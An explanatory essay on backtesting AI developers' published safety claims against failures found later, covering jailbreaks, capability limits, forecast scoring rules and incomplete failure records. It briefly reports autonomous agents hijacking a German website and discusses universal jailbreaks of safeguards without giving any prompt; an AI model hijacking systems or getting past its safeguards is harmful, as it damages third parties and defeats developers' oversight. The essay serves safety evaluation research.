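# Backtesting AI safety claims against failures discovered later

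## What it means to backtest a safety claim

AI developers test their models before release and publish claims about how safe they are. Backtesting those claims means scoring them against what people have discovered since. The term comes from banking, and the purpose is to learn how well safety testing predicts later problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, gives reason for doubt by describing an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

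Suppose a developer releases a chatbot on 3 March. In the accompanying document, the developer writes that the safeguard against requests for help with nerve agents holds, citing 500 hours of attacks by outside testers, none of whom got through. On 20 May a security researcher publishes a prompt that gets through and would have worked on the day of release. The safeguard did not hold, but the developer's account of the testing is still true. We need some definitions to work out exactly what went wrong.

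### Claims, failures and dates

The document in the example is a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, safeguards and known risks. A safety claim is a dated statement, in a system card or elsewhere, about how a system will or will not behave, which its author offers in support of a decision such as release. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes statements that only imply a system is acceptably safe, so a reassuring table of scores could count. The broader definition suits an audit of documents, but the narrower one works better for a backtest, which needs wording specific enough to compare with an event.

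The prompt of 20 May is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If the same prompt worked across many different harmful requests, it would be a universal jailbreak. Misuse, by contrast, means a person using the system to do harm, or trying to. The researcher who published the prompt did not misuse the system, and plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak. A fraudster, for example, can ask for a polite business letter.

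An event counts as a failure if it contradicts a safety claim under a rule fixed in advance. The same event can therefore be a failure of one claim and irrelevant to another.

The claim date is 3 March, and anyone reconstructing what the developer could have known may use only information available by then. The discovery date is 20 May, though the weakness had been there for 78 days. The outcome window is the fixed period after the claim date in which failures count. The developer's claim passes with a 60-day window but fails with a 90-day one, so the scorer must choose the window before looking at the outcomes.

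### Four kinds of claim

Developers make claims of quite different logical shapes, and an event that sinks one may leave another untouched.

Some claims state a rate, such as "fewer than 2 in 100,000 replies break the rules". A single bad reply can't refute such a claim. A service that gives 10 million replies a day could produce nearly 200 bad ones daily and the claim would still be true. To refute it, someone has to draw a large sample from the traffic the developer had in mind and find a rate that exceeds the claimed limit by more than chance would explain. Usually only the developer can do this, because it holds the logs. The count must also use the same unit as the claim. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the post launching two versions of one model, the AI company Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use, trigger on average in less than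 5% of sessions. Testing that claim requires a count per session rather than per reply.

In the same post, Anthropic reported that outsiders, offered rewards for breaking Fable 5's safeguards, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Only facts about the testing could make this report false, such as a tester having found one or the testing having taken fewer hours. The report would still be true if somebody found a universal jailbreak months later. But Anthropic also concluded that its safeguards "are now robust enough for a general release". A backtest needs to score that conclusion rather than the report, because the release rested on it.

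Whether a jailbreak refutes the inference depends on how much effort it takes and how quickly Anthropic responds. Anthropic conceded in the post that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones take so much time and so many resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. By that standard, the safeguards clearly fail if an easy jailbreak spreads for weeks before the company reacts, but not if an expert team needs a month to develop one. A fair backtest would also record that the evidence on the claim date was mixed, because the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

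A capability limit is a claim that a model cannot do something, for instance that it "cannot give meaningful help with X". One well-documented success refutes it. Tests can show that a capability is present much more firmly than that it is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a completed task sets a lower bound on what a system can do. A failed task sets no upper bound, since a better prompt or more attempts might have succeeded. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case in which Meta tested a model's hacking skills and concluded that it had no dangerous ones. Other researchers repeated the tests with more effort to draw out the model's abilities, and its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The post concludes that the model still lacked dangerous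 hacking skills, so Meta's claim was true even though its reasoning did not support it. A backtest that looked only at outcomes would have missed the faulty reasoning.

Whether a later failure contradicts a claim about a model's capability limits depends on where the developer set the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same launch judged that Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, on defending crops against an engineered plant disease, two of three teams of general biologists with access to the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. The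 company also wrote that the model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. A report that an expert group had used Mythos 5 to speed up dangerous work would therefore be alarming but consistent with the card. Only evidence that the model had replaced the specialists would contradict it.

Overall judgements such as "risk is low" are the hardest to refute. In the same card, Anthropic put the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A disaster would be evidence against that judgement but wouldn't refute it, because improbable events do happen, and a year without one would support it only weakly. Anthropic first wrote "low" in the card's executive summary and "very low" in the detailed section, then corrected the summary on 25 June, sixteen days after release. It gave no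 probability for either phrase. To score such a judgement, one would need the developer to specify a probability, an event and a time period, or else to pool many judgements and see how often harm followed a rating of "low".

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) identified 56 safety claims about self-harm, violent content and bias in parts of the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or test procedures that outsiders cannot observe or repeat. Even when a claim is testable, bad behaviour may not contradict it. One of their examples is a statement that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so an instance of compliance supports the claim.

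Their study also shows why the rule for what counts against a claim has to be set first. Suppose a model refuses a request but complies when the request is reworded. Three researchers separately judged whether this would count against each testable claim, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the researchers counted a list of ethnic slurs from Claude as a counterexample to a sentence about its results on a bias benchmark, which ended with the assertion that the model's behaviour "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Anthropic could object, with some justification, that the sentence was about the benchmark.

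### Four outcomes, of which misses are one

Once the claim, the rule and the window are fixed, a safety verdict can turn out in four ways. A reassurance is correct if no failure comes to light within the window, and a miss if one does. A warning is correct if a failure within the window confirms it, and a false alarm otherwise.

News about AI safety consists mostly of misses, cases where a developer vouched for a safeguard and somebody broke it. Misses alone are weak evidence of how good a test is. Suppose two teams each judge the same 100 releases, 20 of which later fail.

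| Outcome | Verdict | Failure in the window? | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reassurance | safe | no | 0 | 74 |
| Miss | safe | yes | 0 | 4 |
| Correct warning | unsafe | yes | 20 | 16 |
| False alarm | unsafe | no | 80 | 6 |

Team A has no misses because it warned about everything, so its verdicts carry no information. Team B missed four failures but is far more useful. Ranking the teams by misses therefore puts them in the wrong order. A count of misses also leaves out how many reassurances a team gave, and four misses in 78 reassurances is a better record than four in five.

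Warnings about AI are much harder to check than reassurances that led to a release, because acting on a warning tends to remove the conditions that would test it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers, because it thought general access was too risky without stronger safeguards. If no attack with the model ever comes to light, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent, and we could not tell which from the record.

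### Looking back and registering ahead

A retrospective backtest takes claims that developers have already published and checks them against what happened next. It is quick and can cover years of releases at once, but the person scoring usually knows the outcomes already, which can bias how they choose cases and read vague sentences. A forecast registered in advance avoids this bias because the forecaster writes down the prediction and the scoring rule before the outcome exists. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of this kind, made at OpenAI, for rates of unwanted behaviour. Such forecasts can't be scored until the full outcome window has passed, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

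The idea of grading AI safety predictions goes back at least to 2024, when Alan Chan proposed "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. He credits an earlier blog post with a brief version of the idea. Chan reasoned that a model will meet a far wider range of conditions in use than in any test, so decision-makers need to know how well its developer understands what the tests imply. In a prediction evaluation, the developer sees the results of an initial set of tests and predicts the results of a second set without running them. A judge then compares the predictions with what the model does.

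Chan gives the example of a regulator who must approve high-risk models. The developer submits its model and test results. The regulator then builds new tests for the same category of task, with more varied inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run them. The regulator describes each test in detail and asks the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason for caution. It might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block deployment until the developer predicts better.

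Chan puts chance accuracy at about 50% for yes/no questions, but that is a fair baseline only if the answers split evenly. If the model fails nine tests in ten, a developer who always predicts failure is right 90% of the time. In his appendix, Chan offers a better baseline, the accuracy of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

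Chan also writes in the appendix that underestimating a dangerous capability may harm society more than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers would then learn to overestimate everything, as Team A did. To prevent this, Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate across many evaluations.

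He openly questions whether any of this is worthwhile. A developer who is unsure how far its tests generalise could skip the predictions and run a wider range of tests. If those also came out well, it might be justified in thinking the model safe, even though some individual results had surprised it. Developers may also differ too little in prediction skill for it to be worth measuring case by case; perhaps they are all bad at it. And nobody had established how feasible it is to predict test results without running the model, or how much information the predictor should have.

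The objection about running more tests is strong against prediction evaluations, because both options stay inside the laboratory, but it is weaker against a backtest. A developer can learn more about a model by running more tests on it, but only outcomes from use can show whether passing such tests has been associated with safe use in the past. Chan's scheme does not collect those outcomes. It assumes that a developer who cannot predict the second set of tests probably cannot predict the real world either. That is plausible, but it is much less certain that a developer who can predict the tests can also predict the real world. The developer might predict a regulator's tests well, perhaps by running them on a similar model, and still have no idea what problems millions of users will find.

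### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored a whole collection of system-card claims against failures discovered later, though several come close.

Most existing scorecards grade documents or policies. Samadi rates how well a public document supports its claims, from 0 to 4 in eight categories, and says the score does not measure the model's safety. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, on transparency and on whether outsiders could verify the results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators, but the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies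 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company could do well on any of these and still predict its own models' failures poorly.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 model cards, shorter documents of the same family, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and compared them with real incidents in the AI Incident Database. They were matching the kinds of risk that developers write about against the kinds that occur, and did not test whether a particular claim about a particular model held.

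Moshood and colleagues come closest, since they trace counterexamples back to individual claims. They reworded 97 harmful requests into 1,836 variants and gave them to both models. Nine of the claims they had identified were tested by at least one request and would be contradicted if a model failed to refuse. They found counterexamples to six of the nine. But they produced these failures themselves, in a test they designed, so the result shows that the claims could be broken, not whether anyone broke them in use. The study also gives a reason for caution in any future backtest built on reported jailbreaks. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to have complied with a reworded request, but only 19 held up when three researchers checked them by hand.

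## How to score a claim against what happened

A safety claim has to be stated as a forecast of a definite event before anyone can score it. The developer in the nerve-agent example wrote only that its safeguard holds. A scorable version might read: "We estimate a 10% chance that, within 90 days of release, someone will publish a prompt that gets the public version of this chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent." This specifies an event, an outcome window, a population (the public version, not an internal one or a later update) and a probability. If the developer leaves out the population, it can dismiss a jailbreak by saying the prompt worked only on a version it hadn't meant.

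For a claim about a rate, the population is a body of traffic, such as chats with adult users.

Most published claims describe an event well enough for a scorer to work with. What they usually lack is the number.

### Turning words into probabilities

In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "Very low but not negligible". The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but neither attached a probability to it. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Because METR's judgement relied partly on these early outcomes, a backtest should record it as a separate claim with a later date.

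By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the reasoning quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, the company thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. The "low" rating therefore combines an estimate with a safety margin, and readers can't separate the two. They also can't tell whether the risk went from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 1%.

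American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when an official estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

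If a claim uses a word like "likely" instead of a probability, the scorer can ask the author for a number, have readers infer one, or score only the direction of the claim.

Asking authors what probability they meant works best on the claim date. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, expect hindsight to distort later answers. An author who wrote "fair chance" would tend to remember meaning a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. Authors also resist giving numbers, and some told Lehner's team that numbers convey a false precision. But Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat tried using numbers, "to great effect" according to the CIA's *Review War and Chance*.

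The task may be harder for AI developers. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though the attempt could improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they proposed a Delphi exercise in which language models estimate separately, then revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasons.

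An author's forecast isn't always more accurate than an outsider's. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI agents, each agent designed experiments and gave probabilities for outcomes it had registered in advance. Another model, given only the source paper and the registrations, forecast about as accurately as the agent. Averaging the forecasts of six such outside models gave slightly better accuracy than the agent's own forecasts. A developer with unpublished test results may well have a larger advantage over outsiders than these agents had, but a backtest could check that by collecting forecasts from both.

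Lehner and colleagues developed a way to score forecasts using readers when the author can't or won't help. They extracted 237 predicted events from 14 political forecasts, including two US intelligence estimates. For each event, readers wrote down the probability the document conveyed, ignoring their own beliefs. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the readers' numbers, then judged whether the event had happened. The three readers who covered every document agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.70), although one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%.

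Readers may already know the outcome, which is a weakness of this method. Lehner and colleagues compared forecasts read before the events with others read years afterwards, and found no sign that knowing the outcome had inflated accuracy. But the two groups contained different forecasts from different years, and the team still advised including some readers who know nothing about the subject. Such readers may be hard to find after a well-publicised jailbreak.

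Rater errors are a bigger problem for AI safety than they were for politics. Lehner and colleagues found that when two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, and estimated from this that each was right about 88% of the time. Correcting for these errors barely changed their results, because events that happened and events that didn't were both common in their sample. Safety claims, however, may rarely fail. If 2% of claims fail and a rater has a 12% chance of mislabeling any claim, the rater will record about 13.5% of claims as failures, and most of those claims will not have failed.

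Tables that convert words into probabilities don't suit catastrophic risks, although using one would be quicker than recruiting readers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled such a table from studies of how people use 115 expressions. It puts "unlikely" at about 20% and "very unlikely" at about 12%. Kent's scale puts "almost certainly not" at 7%, give or take 5. A company that rates the risk of catastrophe as "very low" surely doesn't mean 12%. It could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

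Language models could replace the human readers cheaply. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models' numbers were close to human averages overall, though they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. The paper also cites an earlier finding that models assign a higher number to the same phrase when they believe the statement it describes. A model that knows a safeguard broke may therefore read "a break is unlikely" as a higher probability than the developer intended, which would make the old claim look more accurate than it was.

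Duan and colleagues study how models express doubt. For each phrase, they fit the number that best explains how often the answers containing it were right, so they don't have to interpret the phrase themselves. The same method could work for safety ratings, and would show what "low" has meant in practice. But it needs a long record of outcomes, which is what a backtest is meant to build.

The remaining option is to score only the direction of the claims, by classing each as a reassurance or a warning and counting how many were right. This requires no probabilities, but a developer who privately thinks a failure is 5% likely and one who thinks it is 45% likely both count as having said "safe".

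### Scores that reward honesty

A forecaster gives a probability p that a release will fail within the window, and y is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns p and y into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest.

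The obvious penalty, the absolute difference between p and y, fails this test. A forecaster who believes that failure is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest when p is 0, so the forecaster does best by calling failure impossible. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, lists the equivalent linear score among improper rules that people still use.

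The Brier score squares the distance:

(p − y)²

If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected squared-error penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating q.

The logarithmic or log score, also strictly proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

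−ln p if the release fails, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but a log penalty has no upper limit. Under the log rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and no later success can make up for it. Some papers, including *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), reverse the signs so that higher scores are better, so it helps to check whether a high published score is good or bad.

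Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. This matters a great deal for rare failures. Suppose one release in 100 fails, and one forecaster gave each release a one-in-a-million chance of failure while another gave each 10%. Compared with the observed rate of 1%, the first forecast was too low by a factor of 10,000 and the second was too high by a factor of ten. The first forecaster still gets the better Brier score, 0.010 against 0.018 (lower is better). The second gets the better log score, 0.127 against 0.138 (again, lower is better).

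*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reports that the Brier score treats errors above and below the true probability alike, while the log score does not, and concludes that the choice between them should depend on what the forecast is for. For severe and rare failures, the log score is the safer choice. The scorer should choose the rule before seeing the outcomes.

### Five releases, two failures

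Suppose evaluators A and B assess the same five releases. A gives each release a 5% chance of failing within the window, B gives each a 30% chance, and two of the five fail.

A's Brier penalty is 0.95² = 0.9025 for each of the two failures and 0.05² = 0.0025 for each of the three releases that held. These add up to 1.8125, an average of 0.3625. The table gives the same calculation for B and some constant forecasts.

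| Forecast for every release | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 5% | 0.3625 | 1.23 |
| B: 30% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Previous failure rate: 10% | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Coin toss: 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Actual failure rate: 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

B scored much better than A. But B only tied with a constant 50% forecast on the Brier score and did very slightly worse on the log score, so beating A was no great achievement. A constant 40% forecast scored best, but it would be an unfair baseline because nobody could have known that figure until the window closed.

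A fair baseline uses only what people knew on the claim date. If one of the ten previous releases had failed, a forecaster with no other information could have said 10% each time and scored 0.33. B's score is 0.08 better than that, which shows some skill, and A's is about 0.03 worse. Zhang and Stadie (2026) measure forecasting models this way in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, subtracting the model's Brier score from that of a crowd of forecasters.

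Dividing the difference by the baseline's penalty gives a percentage improvement, which forecasters call a skill score. *Forecasting* lists this as improper too, because the division gives forecasters a reason to report numbers they don't believe. In the extreme case of a single release with a 10% baseline, a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% would get the best expected percentage by saying about 0.5%. Subtraction gives no such incentive, because the forecaster can't change the baseline's penalty.

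Skill also differs from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The constant 40% is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't distinguish the two releases that failed from the three that didn't. An evaluator who had given 80% to the two that failed and 10% to the others would have scored 0.022. Standard methods can split a Brier score into parts for calibration and for telling cases apart. Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that these methods generally assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. A record that mixes jailbreaks, fraud and dangerous capabilities doesn't meet that assumption, so it needs methods such as theirs that allow for different topics and unequal weights.

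The choice of which claims to publish can also distort the average score. The political forecasts that Lehner and colleagues studied looked poor on average error but were well calibrated, with stated and observed frequencies about 11 percentage points apart. They attributed this to authors writing about hard questions and leaving out the obvious ones. System cards may have the opposite bias. If developers mostly publish reassurances that rarely fail, their Brier scores will look excellent whatever their skill. For example, if 2% of claims fail, a forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of failure scores 0.02.

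### Scoring a rate

When a developer can count bad replies, a single yes or no for the whole release throws information away. Suppose a scorer draws a sample of N replies and finds K bad ones. The binomial negative log-likelihood of a predicted rate p is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

This is the log score summed over all the replies in the sample, counting each reply as a separate chance to fail. Williams and colleagues divided this sum by N and used the result to test their forecasts for GPT-5.4.

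If a developer predicts 2 bad replies per 100,000, a rival predicts 5, and a sample of 100,000 contains 6 bad replies, the developer's penalty is 66.9 and the rival's is 64.4. The gap of 2.5 means the count was about 12 times as probable under the rival's forecast, because e^2.5 is about 12.

If the developer had claimed "at most 2 per 100,000", this would be the wrong comparison, because a ceiling is not a best estimate and the developer shouldn't lose points if the true rate is far below it. The scorer can instead calculate how likely a count at least this high would be if the true rate were exactly at the ceiling. Six or more bad replies would then turn up about 1.7% of the time, which is good evidence against the claim. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) deals with the wider problem of forecasts that give a set of probabilities, for which a fixed scoring rule can't in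 general guarantee honest reports. The practical solution is to ask developers for a best estimate as well as a ceiling.

Predicted rates often come from counts in an earlier test, and such a count may be zero. A prediction of exactly zero earns an infinite penalty as soon as one failure occurs. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by replacing K/N with:

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the test results. Zero failures in 3,000 trials becomes a rate of about 1 in 6,000. Another common method, Laplace smoothing, adds a whole failure and a whole success and gives about 1 in 3,000. The twofold difference comes entirely from the choice of method, so the exact value of a rate smoothed from zero failures means little.

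Williams and colleagues cared most about forecasts that were wrong by a large factor, so they also reported the symmetric multiplicative error. For a predicted rate r₁ and an observed rate r₂, this is the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁. If the observed rate is 6 per 100,000, forecasts of 2 and 18 per 100,000 both have an error of 3.

This measure is easy to understand but unstable when counts are small. In a sample of 100,000 replies, going from no bad replies to one triples the smoothed rate. The team considered the measure unsuitable for statistical testing and used the likelihood for that instead. But when the likelihood is averaged over many kinds of misbehaviour, common kinds dominate. It penalizes a factor-of-two error about 100 times as heavily for something that happens 100 times per 100,000 replies as for something that happens once.

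### What a test with no failures proves

Developers often report that a model failed none of its tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing no failures.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with 10 million uses would have about 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

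Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The bound doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because attackers keep searching until they find a prompt that works instead of drawing prompts at random.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure in the test. New kinds of misbehaviour are easy to overlook, so when Williams and colleagues searched real traffic for them, they assumed more cautiously that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled items, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was about 0.003%, nearly seven times the plain zero-failure bound. They warned that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations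 would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it would is about 10%.

### How little twenty claims can show

The same arithmetic limits what a backtest can show from a developer's record. Suppose a developer made 20 independent claims and gave each a 5% chance of failing. If those numbers are right, the expected number of failures is one, and four or more would occur only about 1.6% of the time. Four failures would be strong evidence that the developer underestimates risk.

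But the test would often miss a poor forecaster. If the true failure rate were 20%, four times what the developer said, four or more failures would occur only about 59% of the time. Even 20 claims without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. With 40 claims and a cut-off of six failures, the test would be more reliable, wrongly flagging a calibrated developer 1.4% of the time and detecting the poor one 84% of the time.

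Claims about AI models are unlikely to be independent. A developer may use the same training methods, safeguards and tests for several models in a row, so one new attack could break all of them. Suppose the 20 claims fall into four families of five, and the claims in each family either all hold or all fail, so that a single event can produce five failures. The chance of four or more failures for a perfectly calibrated developer rises from 1.6% to 18.5%, while the chance of catching the developer whose true rate is 20% stays at 59%. Real claims probably lie between independence and this complete dependence within families. A scorer should therefore group related claims before calculating how surprising a result is.

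Pooling claims from several developers would give a larger sample but hide which developers forecast poorly. Even pooling may not be enough for claims of 1% or less. If twenty 1% claims are accurate, there is only about a one in five chance of seeing any failure among them, so a scorer could hardly tell a developer whose estimates were right from one whose estimates were off by a factor of three.

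### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

None of the scores so far accounts for harm, so a failed claim about biological weapons counts the same as a failed claim about rude replies.

Severity weights can fix this if they depend only on the claim. A scorer might multiply the whole penalty for a biological-weapons claim by 20, whether or not the safeguard fails. The forecaster's best answer for that claim stays the same, so the score remains proper. However, unequal weights make the average of a small record noisier. If one claim out of 20 has a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average of four equally weighted claims.

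Weights that depend on the outcome can distort forecasts. Chan warned that heavier penalties for underestimating a danger encourage exaggeration. For example, if a scorer uses the Brier score but multiplies the penalty by ten whenever a failure occurs, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 34%. Readers then can't tell whether a reported 34% is an honest estimate or an inflated 5%.

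The usual reply is to score the probabilities properly and weigh the harms when making the decision. Suppose a failure would do 20 times as much harm as delaying the release, and the delay would prevent it. The decision-maker should delay whenever the probability of failure exceeds 5%. A forecast of 6% is enough to justify delaying the release, so the forecaster doesn't need to exaggerate it.

A score can reflect the relative harm of misses and false alarms without encouraging exaggeration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a family of scores built around a decision threshold, θ. In one version, a forecast above θ counts as a warning and receives a penalty of θ if no failure follows, while a forecast below θ counts as a reassurance and receives a penalty of 1 − θ if a failure does. With θ at 10%, the penalty for a miss is nine times that for a false alarm. For the five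 releases above, evaluator A's two misses add up to a penalty of 1.8, and evaluator B's three false alarms add up to 0.3. Forecasters lose nothing by being honest under this rule, because a warning has the lower expected penalty exactly when they believe the risk exceeds 10%. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, since it scores forecasts of 11% and 90% identically, so it works best alongside the Brier or log score.

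A proper score encourages honesty only in people who care about the score. A developer who knows that a forecast of 6% will block a release has a strong reason to say 4%, and a slightly worse Brier score months later is unlikely to change that. Bank supervisors deal with a similar temptation by raising capital requirements when a bank's losses exceed its forecasts too often. This is an asymmetric penalty of the kind that proper scoring avoids. For AI, a regulator could instead take the forecast from someone who gains nothing from the release, and score the developer's forecast alongside it.

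## Why the record of failures is incomplete

Using any of these scores requires knowing whether each release failed, but a scorer usually knows only whether anyone has reported a failure. A published jailbreak that contradicts the claim shows that the release failed. If nobody has reported a failure, the safeguard may be sound, or few people may have attacked it, or somebody may have broken it and told no one, or the developer may have fixed the flaw before outsiders noticed. Recording "no failure" in all these cases makes developers' records look better than they are, especially for developers whose models attract the least attention.

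### Claims that haven't had time to fail

On 5 December, a scorer using a 90-day window can't yet give a final score to a safety claim about a model released in October. The claim is censored, meaning that no failure is known so far but observation has stopped or is still going on.

Suppose a developer has made ten claims. One failed on day 20 and another on day 80. Four have held for the full 90 days, and the other four are only 60 days old and haven't failed so far. Counting two failures in ten puts the 90-day failure rate at 20%, which is too low because the four newer claims could still fail between days 61 and 90. Leaving those four out gives two in six, or 33%, which is too high because it ignores the 60 days they have already held.

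Time-to-failure analysis, which medical researchers use to study patient survival, counts each claim for as long as someone was watching it. Ten claims were under observation on day 20, and one failed that day. Five were under observation on day 80, and one failed that day. The estimated chance of lasting 90 days is therefore 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%, so the estimated failure rate is 28%. This method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that claims no longer being watched would have failed at the same rate as those still under observation. That is reasonable if observation ended because the claims are new, but much less so if it ended because the developer withdrew the model over a concern.

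The scorer also has to make sure that the forecast and the window cover the same length of time. The hazard is the rate at which claims that have held so far are failing. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance of failure within a year means a 90% chance of lasting the year, and the chance of failure within 90 days is:

1 − 0.9^(90/365) ≈ 2.6%

A developer who forecast 10% for the year should therefore be scored on 2.6% if the scorer looks after 90 days.

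The hazard is probably not constant, though. Jailbreakers, security researchers and journalists all try a new model in its first days, so the easy flaws tend to come out early. If half of the year's total hazard falls in the first 90 days, the chance of failure in that period is about 5.1%, twice the figure above. The hazard can also rise later if somebody invents a new kind of attack, the developer connects the model to new tools, or use grows quickly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. Even if each conversation were equally risky all year, the hazard per day would have nearly tripled. A scorer would do better to ask for separate forecasts for 30, 90 and 365 days than to convert one number.

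Failures can also be discovered long after they happen. In September 2026 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, wrote that Reuters had just linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If a claim made at the start of May had ruled out such an event, a scorer who stopped checking after 90 days would have marked the claim as correct. One remedy is to count failures that occur within the 90 days but wait several more months for reports of them.

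### How hard people looked

Suppose two chatbots have the same weakness, and every 100 hours of attacks has a 1% chance of exposing it. If outsiders spend 10,000 hours attacking the popular one, they have a 63% chance of finding the weakness. If they spend 500 hours on the other, the chance is 5%. The popular chatbot will probably have the worse record, although the two are equally unsafe.

The amount of searching also determines how much we can learn when nobody finds a weakness. Say we thought beforehand that each chatbot had a 50% chance of having the weakness. If nobody finds it in 10,000 hours, we should lower that estimate to about 27%, but after only 500 hours, we should lower it just to 49%.

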